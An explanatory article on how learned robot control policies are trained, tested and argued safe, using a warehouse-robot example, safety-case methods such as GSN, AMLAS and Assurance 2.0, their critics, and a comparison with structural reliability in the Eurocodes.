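# Validating learned robot policies: statistical evidence, structural guarantees and safety cases

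## Learned robot policies and what it means to validate one

A robot policy is the rule that maps a robot's sensor readings to its next movements. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Engineers set these numbers by training the network on data instead of writing them by hand. Validating a learned policy means showing that it is fit and safe for a stated use. For a robot that works near people, showing that the policy is safe is the harder part.

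Consider a warehouse robot with wheels and two arms. It takes crates from shelves and carries them to packing stations along aisles where staff walk all day. A single learned policy controls the wheels and arms based on camera images, joint positions and a short instruction, such as to bring the blue crate to station four.

The robot runs in a loop. Its sensors produce an observation, the policy computes a short sequence of movements, a conventional controller converts these into motor commands, and the motion changes what the cameras pick up next. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, write the policy as

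$$(a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of observations up to time $t$, $g$ is the task, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and the $a$'s are the next $H$ actions. The sign $\sim$ means that the robot draws an action sequence from the probability distribution that the network defines. The robot carries out the first $K$ of the $H$ actions and then takes a new observation. If $K$ is 20 and someone steps into the aisle at step 2, the policy cannot respond until step 20 is over.

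### How training produces a policy

Demonstrations are still the main source of robot policies, according to the field review in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). In imitation learning, a person typically steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records observations and actions. Behaviour cloning, the basic method, then adjusts $\theta$ to minimise $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)]$ over the recordings, which makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

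A skilled operator seldom lets a crate slip halfway off a shelf, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do when one does. The policy's own small errors can put the robot in such situations, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too. As Gao and colleagues point out, low error on the recorded data therefore does not guarantee success once the policy is running the robot. The DAgger algorithm has an expert label the situations that the policy itself reaches, then retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset. This helps to the extent that the expert's corrections cover the failures that matter.

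Reinforcement learning trains the policy with a score instead of a demonstrator. The robot tries actions, often in simulation, and software computes a reward $r_t$ at each step. Training adjusts $\theta$ to increase the expected total $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The gains can be large. One system in the survey by Gao and colleagues, which started from 20 to 30 demonstrations and let people intervene while the robot practised, reached a mean success rate of 100%, against 49.7% for imitation alone. But training optimises only what the reward measures. If the warehouse robot is rewarded for crates delivered per hour and there is no term for passing distance, nothing in training pushes it to keep clear of people.

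A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts as a network trained on images and text from the web, which developers then fine-tune on robot trajectories. It inherits broad knowledge of objects and words from the web training, as *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes for early examples such as RT-2, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$. The robot-specific training is usually imitation, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning, so the three methods overlap. The warehouse robot could well have been trained with all three.

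Many VLAs use randomness to generate their actions because demonstrators perform the same task differently. One grasps a cup by the handle, another by the rim, and the average of the two grasps can fail to hold the cup. $\pi_0$ avoids averaging by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps into one action sequence, so different noise can lead to different grasps. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general move towards generators of this kind and away from choosing among discrete action codes.

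### Where the variation comes from

Let $s$ be everything outside the policy that affects one trial, meaning one attempt at a task: where the crates lie, the light, the floor, where people walk. Let $D$ be the distribution of such situations in the warehouse, and $f(s)$ the probability that the policy fails in situation $s$. The true failure rate is

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}[f(s)]$$

Random sampling inside the policy puts $f(s)$ between 0 and 1, so the robot may succeed and then fail from an identical start. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, isolated this effect by freezing a policy's parameters and replacing its fresh noise with a single constant noise vector. On a real arm that picks up blocks, ordinary sampling succeeded 80% of the time. With one fixed vector, the arm succeeded in 49 of 50 test trials, and with another in 2 of 50. Sampling also makes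 measurements vary. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), independent re-runs of the same policies shifted measured rates by up to 2.75 percentage points, which was enough to undo two findings whose confidence intervals had excluded zero.

Variation in the world enters through $D$. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) had two policies fold a shirt with real robot arms, 25 times each, from five fixed starting arrangements. The overall success rates were 72% and 80%, but both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Favouring the easy arrangements in testing would have produced much higher overall success rates.

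The true rate $p$ is also unknown and has to be estimated from a count. For 18 successes in 25 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 52% to 86%, if the trials are independent. More trials narrow that interval but don't change the policy or the warehouse. The estimate also applies to only one set of parameters. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) notes that its confidence intervals cover the testing of a given trained network and leave out the variation between training runs. If the warehouse operator installs a retrained version, the old count still describes the previous policy.

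Switching off the randomness makes a failure repeatable, which helps with debugging, but it does little to reveal the failure beforehand. With the noise fixed, $f(s)$ becomes 0 or 1, and $p$ is the probability that the warehouse produces a situation from the set $F$ in which the policy fails. Nobody has a list of the members of $F$, and a small change in a scene may cross its boundary. ACT, an imitation-learning method, ordinarily fixes its internal random variable at the average value, so the same input gives the same actions. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested ACT around simulated people, and it still hit them in 10.2% of episodes.

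### What "hard to interpret" means

Although anyone with a copy of the network can read every parameter and calculate its output for a given image, instruction and noise sample, no one can predict from the parameters how the robot will behave in a new scene without running the policy there or in a simulation of it. By contrast, an engineer can work out where a conventional robot arm's gripper will go from the arm's geometry and control law.

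Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a VLA that reliably put a can of soup into a basket but dropped it on the floor when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left. They argue that there is no principled way to learn why such a robot failed other than by watching it. Their own experiments partly qualify this claim. They recorded the internal activity of a policy called $\pi_{0.5}$ during one task and injected it during another. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes the robot reproduced the movements of the first task, which suggests that the network had stored a path to fixed coordinates more than a notion of "the basket". This explains the spilled soup, but only after the failure, and the effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1% and 57.0%.

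A policy's network can encode information that does not control what the robot does, so an inspector who found "blue crate" encoded in the warehouse robot's network would learn little about which crate it was going to lift. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. A simple classifier could identify the newly requested object from the policies' internal activity with high accuracy, but the robots mostly went for the original one. In real-world trials, $\pi_{0.5}$ picked up the original object 74.2% of the time and the requested one 5.8% of the time. For GR00T N1.7, another VLA, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%.

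The tools also need checking. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested a fast approximate method for finding which layers influence the actions. It agreed closely with the slower direct method on GR00T N1.7 but not on $\pi_{0.5}$. Engineers still cannot inspect the internals of a large network to detect errors and gaps in what its training covered, as the National Academies judged in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

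### Hazard, risk and operating conditions

Most of the vocabulary of safety engineering is older than learned policies. Harm is injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a loaded robot rolling towards a blind corner as someone approaches from the other side. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so frequent bruises and a rare crushed hand both add to it.

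No machine has zero risk. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. That level changes over time and between uses. The Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept today, and the same aircraft can have one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military use. For the warehouse, someone has to decide how much risk to the staff is tolerable before anyone can judge whether the robot meets that limit.

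Verification checks a system against its specification. If the specification requires the robot to stop within half a metre once its scanner detects a person, engineers can verify this by measuring stopping distances at full load. Validation checks that meeting the specification makes the robot fit and safe for real use. It might reveal a case the specification omits, such as a worker crouching behind a pallet, below the scanner's beam. Learned policies are awkward to verify because their developers supply examples instead of written requirements. For instance, the training data may contain many pictures of people without defining what a person is.

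Every safety claim holds for stated operating conditions, which standards call the operational design domain. These are the places, tasks, people, objects and environments that the claim covers. For the warehouse robot, they might be two named buildings, dry floors, crates of up to 20 kilograms and adult staff. Listing these conditions is easier than knowing whether the training covered them, because the data often define a model's range only implicitly, as the National Academies observe.

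A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a policy is trained or tested and those in which it is used. In the formula above, $D$ changes and $p$ changes with it, even though the policy's parameters stay the same. In the shirt-folding experiment, for example, one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested it again from four of the same starting arrangements, and it failed all 8 trials.

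Larger simulated tests show that how much a policy's success rate drops depends on what changes. A policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.75% of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop tasks, and in 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions. New lighting hardly mattered (94.92%), but changing the robot's starting position reduced success to 60.77%. Under the same kinds of change, the policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 96.2% of trials with altered starting positions but only 58.4% with rearranged objects. The two policies were trained differently, so these figures can't establish which is better, but they suggest that an engineer cannot assume a change that is harmless to one policy will be harmless to another.

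### Failing at a task and causing harm

A success rate measures how often a robot completes its task, so it can miss harm done along the way. It counts a harmless error, such as dropping a towel while folding laundry, as a failure, but may count a delivery as a success even if the robot struck a worker's shoulder while carrying the crate to the right station.

Both patterns occur in tests with real robots. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded collisions separately when three policies flipped and served a pancake. The least successful policy succeeded in 4 of 23 trials and had no collisions, while another succeeded in 11 of 17 and collided twice. These samples are small, but Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation. Among the four learned policies they tested around simulated people, $\pi_0$ completed the most tasks (19%), while ACT, at 10%, had the fewest collisions and kept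 the greatest distance. ACT's advantage may be partly because a policy that gets less done has fewer chances to hit anyone.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied safety rules to existing benchmark tasks. Fifteen policies that succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop trials still broke a rule in 18–28% of them. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one. These violations are less serious than the figures suggest, because the scenes contained no people and one of the rules forbids pushing a bystander object by more than five millimetres. The separation between success and safety scores does carry over to the warehouse. GR00T N1.7 beat the older OpenVLA by 24.8 percentage points on success, but 72.0% of its runs were free of violations, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA.

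Failure and harm are still related. In *SafeManip* (2026), the risk of a violation per safety-relevant event was roughly 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed runs as in successful ones, so a more competent robot is probably safer, other things being equal. But the successful runs were never free of violations. Telling the robot to be careful does not seem to be enough either. In the test scenarios of *SafeStage* (2026), 70.84% of successful runs violated a safety requirement, and adding a general safety reminder to the instruction lowered the share only to 69.98%.

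A high delivery rate is not enough to justify letting the warehouse robot share aisles with people. Its maker might also offer records from other sites, a mathematical proof about part of the system, or a simpler device that stops the wheels when someone comes close. The maker might combine these in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe. People in the aisles could be hurt if that argument were wrong.

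## What a safety case is

A safety case makes a structured argument that must be supported by evidence and that justifies only a specific use of the system in a specific setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes both conditions from the definition in a UK defence standard.

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the wheels stop before the robot reaches a person". Evidence is a trustworthy fact relevant to a claim, such as a set of measured stopping distances. The argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one. The context specifies which robot and buildings the claim covers and what counts as acceptable.

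A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. If the robot has already rolled into someone, that rebuts the claim about the wheels. If the testers measured stopping distances on rough concrete but the warehouse has a polished floor, that undercuts the claim, because the measurements no longer support it even though it may still be true.

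Such doubts can almost always arise because, as Hawkins (2025) points out in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, most safety arguments are inductive. The evidence makes the claim probable but doesn't prove it. The evidence also doesn't come only from tests at the end. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash.

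### Origins

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The regulator began to set goals and require operators to show how they met them, instead of checking compliance with detailed rules. According to Habli and colleagues, the reasoning was that the people who build and run a plant are best placed to decide how to make it safe, and that written rules lag behind a fast-changing technology.

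Other industries adopted safety cases after disasters of their own. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform recommended that operators argue explicitly for the safety of their installations. Railways adopted the approach after a fire at King's Cross station and a train crash at Clapham. Tall residential buildings are the most recent addition.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed at the University of York. It calls claims "goals", evidence "solutions", and the way of splitting a claim into smaller ones a "strategy". Context and assumptions have their own symbols. Kelly's method for filling in the diagram has six steps: state the claim, define its terms, choose a strategy for supporting it, state what the strategy assumes, split the claim into smaller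 ones, and repeat until evidence can support each claim directly. Hawkins applies the method to an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Three claims support it, one for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

### Eight steps of critical-systems engineering

Such a diagram is only as good as the engineering it describes. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out that engineering in eight steps, using aircraft flight control as its model.

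1. Environment: engineers describe the world in which the system will work. For an autopilot this includes the aircraft, the weather and the ways in which sensors fail.
2. System requirements: they state what effect the system must have on that world, such as holding a set altitude, without saying how.
3. Hazard analysis: they look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose dropping when nobody has commanded it.
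4. Safety requirements: they set constraints and acceptable failure rates. In a civil aircraft, for example, no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure.
5. Requirements validation: they check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards, including new ones that the remedies create. A fire-suppression system can itself fail, so they repeat the process until it settles.
6. System specification: they describe how the system will work.
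7. Implementation and verification: they build the system and show that it satisfies the safety requirements, mostly through code reviews, automated analysis of the code and testing.
8. Assurance case: they argue that all of this work is enough to justify the top safety claim. "Assurance case" is the general term, and a safety case is an assurance case about safety.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no failure of verification has caused a modern aircraft accident. They trace all such accidents to failures in requirements validation, which often stem from mistakes in the four steps before it. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor measured a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Rushby explains on his SRI International page that Boeing first designed MCAS to need a second signal, from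 an accelerometer. The company later dropped that condition, so one faulty sensor could set off MCAS in routine flight. As far as Rushby knows, the software did what its requirements specified.

The warehouse robot could fail in the same way if its requirements left out the crouching worker. But the aviation record comes from software that people wrote and checked by slow, expensive methods that the industry understands, so it is no reason to expect verification to be the easy part for a neural network.

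Bloomfield and Rushby say the difficulty with learned components lies in specification and verification, steps 6 and 7. Engineers normally verify a system by understanding how it works in every circumstance. They can do this for the warehouse robot's motor controller, because they wrote its rules. The policy has neither a written specification nor code that they can follow. They can only test the network as a black box, with methods such as random testing and deliberate attempts to make it fail, which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence". They recommend surrounding the network with other components, such as a simpler, well-understood guard that checks its behaviour.

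General-purpose models also make steps 1 to 5 difficult. A company that trains a VLA for customers to adapt to warehouses, kitchens and hospitals cannot describe the environment, so it cannot list the hazards or check requirements against them. Whoever builds the application has to do those steps. The maker of the warehouse robot can do them because it knows the two buildings and the people in them, but specification and verification remain as hard as before.

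A supplier can also cause problems by changing the model later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classical safety case assumes the approved configuration stays fixed, whereas many AI applications depend on models that a third party may update outside the owner's control. The paper focuses mainly on language models. A robot maker can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of the policy and reopening the safety case whenever it retrains.

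### A small case for the warehouse robot

Here is a much-simplified safety case for the warehouse robot, with invented evidence. It has the same structure as the insulin pump's safety case, with one sub-claim for each hazard.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The robot is acceptably safe to carry crates in the aisles while staff work there. |
| Context | Two named buildings, dry floors, adult staff, crates of up to 20 kg. "Acceptably safe" means that the risk from each hazard in the hazard log is within the agreed limit. |
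| Argument | The log contains three hazards: collision, injury by the arms and falling crates. If the maker controls all three, the top claim holds. |
| Sub-claim 1 | The wheels stop before the robot reaches a person. |
| Evidence for 1 | Stopping distances at full load, and tests of the laser scanner that triggers the brakes. |
| Sub-claim 2 | The arms cannot strike or squeeze a person hard enough to cause injury. |
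| Evidence for 2 | The torque limits of the motors, and measured contact forces. |
| Sub-claim 3 (**rests on the learned policy**) | The robot drops a crate near a person at most once in 100,000 deliveries. |
| Evidence for 3 | 2,000 trials with dummies in the aisle and no dropped crate. |
| Defeater for 1 | A worker crouching behind a pallet is below the scanner's beam. |
| Defeater for 3 | The testers packed the crates neatly, but warehouse staff overfill them. |

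The first two sub-claims hold whatever the policy commands, because the scanner, the brakes and the torque limits work independently of it. Sub-claim 3 depends on the policy, because the policy decides where to grip a crate and how fast to swing it round, and nothing else in this design prevents a bad grip.

The crouching worker is a rebutting defeater because sub-claim 1 is false in that situation. The maker has to change the robot, perhaps by adding a lower scanner, and repeat the tests. The overfilled crates undercut sub-claim 3. No crate fell in the 2,000 trials, but the trials used a different sort of crate. The maker could repeat them with crates from the warehouse floor or ban overfilled crates in the context. It could also redesign the task so that the arms lift only when the scanner finds nobody within range, which would make the claim depend much less on the policy.

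The argument row also depends on an unstated claim, that the hazard log is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a side claim, a claim that justifies the step from the sub-claims to the claim above them. If a strap trailing from a crate could trip someone and the log omitted that hazard, all three sub-claims might be true and the top claim false. A mistake like Boeing's would enter the case through this side claim.

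### AMLAS

Sub-claim 3 needs more support than a count of trials. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. In each of its six stages, engineers fill in a template argument with their own claims and evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the method for a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

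In stage 1, scoping, engineers work out what the detector must do for the vehicle to be safe. It must find any stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames, report nonexistent signs in less than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. A 95% rate can be enough because the camera captures each sign in many frames.

Stage 2 translates these requirements into measures that suit machine learning and justifies the translation. The detector has to reach 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard score that combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. It must also keep that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction.

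Stage 3 deals with the data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the car will drive in the UK but the pictures come from Germany, so engineers have to remove signs that British roads don't have. There are too few pictures of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. They also collect separate verification data, independently of the team that develops the model.

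In stage 4 the developers train many candidate networks, record the reasons for their design decisions and choose the candidate with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. Stage 5 is verification on the separate data, which should contain difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Engineers can also prove mathematically that small changes to an image do not alter the output, although Paterson and colleagues say these methods do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

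Stage 6 covers deployment. The car's computer may need a compressed version of the network, which can be less accurate, so engineers repeat the verification on the real hardware. They also monitor the detector in use, in case conditions fall outside those they assumed.

AMLAS helps engineers with specification and verification by using requirements on the data to partly replace a written specification. It starts from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, and the template for stage 1 lists their correctness as an assumption. The six stages therefore don't catch an error in the hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues say engineers need to combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system.

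It is less clear how well AMLAS would suit a robot policy. It is primarily for networks that learn perception and prediction from labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues say that reinforcement learning needs further work, though one team has applied the method to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends drug doses for sepsis. Whether a picture contains a stop sign has one correct answer, but a robot can grip a crate in many acceptable ways, and each movement changes what it sees next. Stage 2 would be particularly difficult because policies are usually scored by success rate, which can rise while the robot keeps bumping into people. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question.

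### Patterns for vision-language-action driving

A VLA also takes instructions, and an instruction can be dangerous. For example, a passenger might tell a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two reusable argument templates for this problem. Engineers use the first to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the second to argue that it accepts safe ones. Both templates split the claim by driving situation, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking or reversing, because the same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

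The second template is needed because a car that refuses every instruction cannot transport its passengers. Hazard analysis ordinarily covers only what can go wrong, so Yu and colleagues added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the system follows a harmless instruction. For the warehouse robot, following the instruction "bring the blue crate to station four" would be a safe event in an empty aisle but a hazard if someone were kneeling under the shelf.

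Yu and colleagues tried the templates on SimLingo, a VLA that drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator. The resulting case applies only to the simulator, and they leave ambiguous and hostile instructions, contradictory sensor information and the handling of uncertainty to future work. The templates help engineers decide which claims they need, but the evidence for those claims is still missing and may be hard to get. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the robots mostly went for the original object after the instruction had changed. A policy that responds so little to its instructions is unlikely to be good at refusing dangerous ones.

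### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were proposing safety cases as the solution. After studying them, she wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), which argues against adopting them as a system of regulation in the United States. Her first argument, she recalled on an engineering mailing list in 2014, was that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which is confirmation bias. She prefers regulators to require a specific process, because a developer who has to follow one can't select which information the regulator receives (Leveson 2014).

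The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 is the standard example of a safety case that failed. Leaking fuel met a hot pipe, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review as saying that the safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years. The review also described a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that record had become a reason to stop looking for hazards.

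In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the manufacturers had written the case without involving the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft. The manufacturers had left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one. He called the result "paper safety". He was also wary of GSN, having seen diagrams that were yards long, and warned that a chart with "the system is safe" at the top can become self-fulfilling. Even so, he considered safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended bringing them in-house, shortening them and renaming them "risk cases".

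Supporters of safety cases accept part of this. In a 2020 reply to the critics, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that developers only write a case once the system is finished, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and reports research suggesting that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. However, a contributor to the 2014 mailing-list debate, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had seen assessors work the same way under safety-case rules as in civil aerospace, with no sign of a systematic bias, though this is one person's experience.

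Hawkins proposes challenging the safety case while it is being written. Each time the writers split a claim into smaller ones, they look for rebutting and undercutting defeaters before going further. Independent reviewers then examine the case, possibly several times during development. Hawkins also separates the argument that the maker has controlled each hazard from the reasons for trusting that argument, such as the competence of the staff, so that supporting detail doesn't obscure the hazards.

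There is little evidence on whether safety cases work. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that industries adopt them because they look sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they help. Leveson's alternative, in which regulators prescribe a process, is difficult to apply to learned policies because the regulator must know a process that reliably produces safe systems. Aviation has such processes for conventional software, but nobody has one for a network that controls a robot's arms. Until one exists, developers will have to argue for their choice of evidence, and stating defeaters explicitly at least gives reviewers something to challenge.

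### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter way of building a case. It allows only five kinds of argument step: making a claim more precise, replacing it with an equivalent one, splitting it into parts, calculating or proving a value, and bringing in evidence. The sub-claims should together entail the claim above them. The people building the case must record every defeater and either refute it or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Someone may also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. The case is complete when nobody can think of credible new information that would change the verdict.

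Sub-claim 3 of the warehouse case would not pass. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, here that no crate fell in 2,000 trials, from the useful claim that the maker wants to draw from it, here at most one drop in 100,000 deliveries. The step between the two requires a theory of why the trials represent real use, and they find that AI evaluation lacks such theories. They also ask how strongly the evidence $E$ favours the claim $C$ over its opposite. One measure, which they take from the statistician I. J. Good, is

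$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

If the trials are independent, a robot that drops one crate in 100,000 would complete 2,000 trials without a drop with probability $(1 - 10^{-5})^{2000} \approx 0.98$. For a robot that is ten times worse, the probability is still about 0.82. The first robot is only 1.2 times as likely to pass as the second, so the trials barely separate an acceptable robot from an unacceptable one. They do rule out a very bad robot, because one that drops a crate in every hundred would have only about a two in a billion chance of completing them without a drop.

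A ratio like this measures the strength of one piece of evidence. Putting a number on confidence in a whole argument is harder, and *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call the available methods fairly weak. They put more weight on the kind of argument, and hold that analytic arguments are generally stronger than probabilistic ones. Their example is the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. An engineer could calculate that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel into an explosive arrangement, but showing that the core contains too little fissile material for a nuclear explosion in any arrangement is much more convincing.

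## How buildings are shown to be safe, and how far the comparison holds

A structural engineer's calculation that a building will stand is an analytic argument of the kind that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer. It relies on mechanics, the physics of how forces act on solid bodies, and the engineer completes it before the building exists. It doesn't prove that the building cannot fall, because nobody knows the exact strength of a particular beam or the weight of the heaviest snowfall in the next 50 years. Structural engineers therefore work with probabilities too.

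### The reliability index

Take a single floor beam. The load effect $E$ is the greatest bending that people, furniture and the floor's own weight will cause in it. The resistance $R$ is the greatest bending it can withstand. The beam survives as long as $R$ is larger than $E$. If both are uncertain, independent of each other and normally distributed, engineers can summarise its safety in one number, the reliability index:

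$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_E}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}}, \qquad P_f = \Phi(-\beta)$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The index is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure, and the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ converts it into a failure probability $P_f$.

Suppose that $R$ has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 50, in some unit of bending, and that $E$ has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 43. The margin then has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50^2 + 43^2} \approx 66$, so $\beta$ is about 3.8. The probability that the beam fails is about 7 in 100,000.

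European engineers aim for roughly that. The Eurocodes are the common European standards for structural design, and they all build on EN 1990. The British edition, BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), sets a target of 3.8 over 50 years for the main parts of ordinary buildings. For damage that is permanent but not dangerous, such as a lasting sag, the target is only 1.5, which means about a 7% chance of such damage. Structural engineers therefore separate poor performance from danger, just as a robot's maker has to separate dropped towels from injured workers.

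The target reliability index for a single year is 4.7, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million. Holický (2017) treats this as the same level of safety as 3.8 over 50 years. The two figures agree if each year's heaviest load is independent of the last, since the failure probability over 50 years is then about 6.5 in 100,000. But *The target reliability of the eurocodes* points out that the standards don't specify which period to use, and that some calculations behind them have used one-year values of 4.45 or 4.2.

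The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of specialists, treats the choice of a target failure probability as a trade-off between the cost of extra material and the expected loss from a collapse. Where extra safety has a normal cost, its *Target Reliability* gives acceptable yearly failure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 for silos and masts, 1 in 100,000 for offices and flats, and 1 in 200,000 for hospitals and high-rise buildings. When lives are at stake, the committee suggests comparing the cost per life saved with that of similar systems. The committee's figure for ordinary flats is nearly eight times the Eurocode's, so even a mature field has no single agreed number for tolerable risk.

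### Partial safety factors

Most designers never calculate $\beta$. They use partial safety factors, which are multipliers that a code committee has chosen so that ordinary designs come out near the target. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, calls this semi-probabilistic design. The committee deals with the probabilities, and the designer has a simple pass-or-fail check:

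$$\gamma_E E_k \le \frac{R_k}{\gamma_M}$$

The characteristic value $E_k$ is a load effect that is unlikely to be exceeded, and the characteristic value $R_k$ is a strength that nearly every such beam will have. In the calculation, the factor $\gamma_E$ increases the load effect and $\gamma_M$ reduces the strength.

For the example beam, let the characteristic values be those with a 5% chance of something worse. The load $E_k$ is then about 321 and the strength $R_k$ about 418. If the beam fails, the most likely cause is an unusually heavy load on an unusually weak beam, with load and strength both about 356. Multiplying $E_k$ by 1.11 and dividing $R_k$ by 1.17 brings both to about that value, so the beam just passes. These factors fit only this example. A code needs factors that work for thousands of designs, and it has separate ones for different loads and materials.

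An older method divides the strength by the load and requires a large enough ratio. The example beam is on average twice as strong as it needs to be, so its ratio is two. If the standard deviation of its strength were 100 instead of 50, the ratio would stay the same, but the failure probability would rise to about 1 in 90. Partial factors let a committee require a larger margin where the uncertainty is greater. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes the same change in foundation design, from an overall factor based on experience and judgement to partial factors.

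The factors are based less on statistics than the formulas suggest. According to a note in BSI's edition, committees set most of them by calibrating to a long tradition of building. In effect, they adjusted the new method until it gave designs much like those that had already stood up. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) calculated the reliability that the rules produce across a large range of design situations. The average reliability was generally above the target, but the scatter was large and a non-negligible share of the designs fell short.

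### Why this is more than counting buildings

An engineer who knew no mechanics could still assess the safety of buildings by counting failures. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure over 50 years is no higher than 7 in 100,000, she would have to watch about 40,000 comparable buildings for that long and see none of them fail. She would still have no evidence about a building with a new shape.

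Mechanics allows an engineer to draw conclusions about a building without testing it. Laboratories measure the stiffness and strength of materials, for example by pulling steel samples until they break and by crushing concrete blocks. The forces on every part of a structure at rest must balance, and this condition, together with the laboratory measurements, determines how a frame of a given shape will carry a given load. The Eurocodes require models based on established theory and practice, checked by experiment where necessary. If no adequate model exists, designers may rely on tests of the structure's components, but must allow for the small number of tests.

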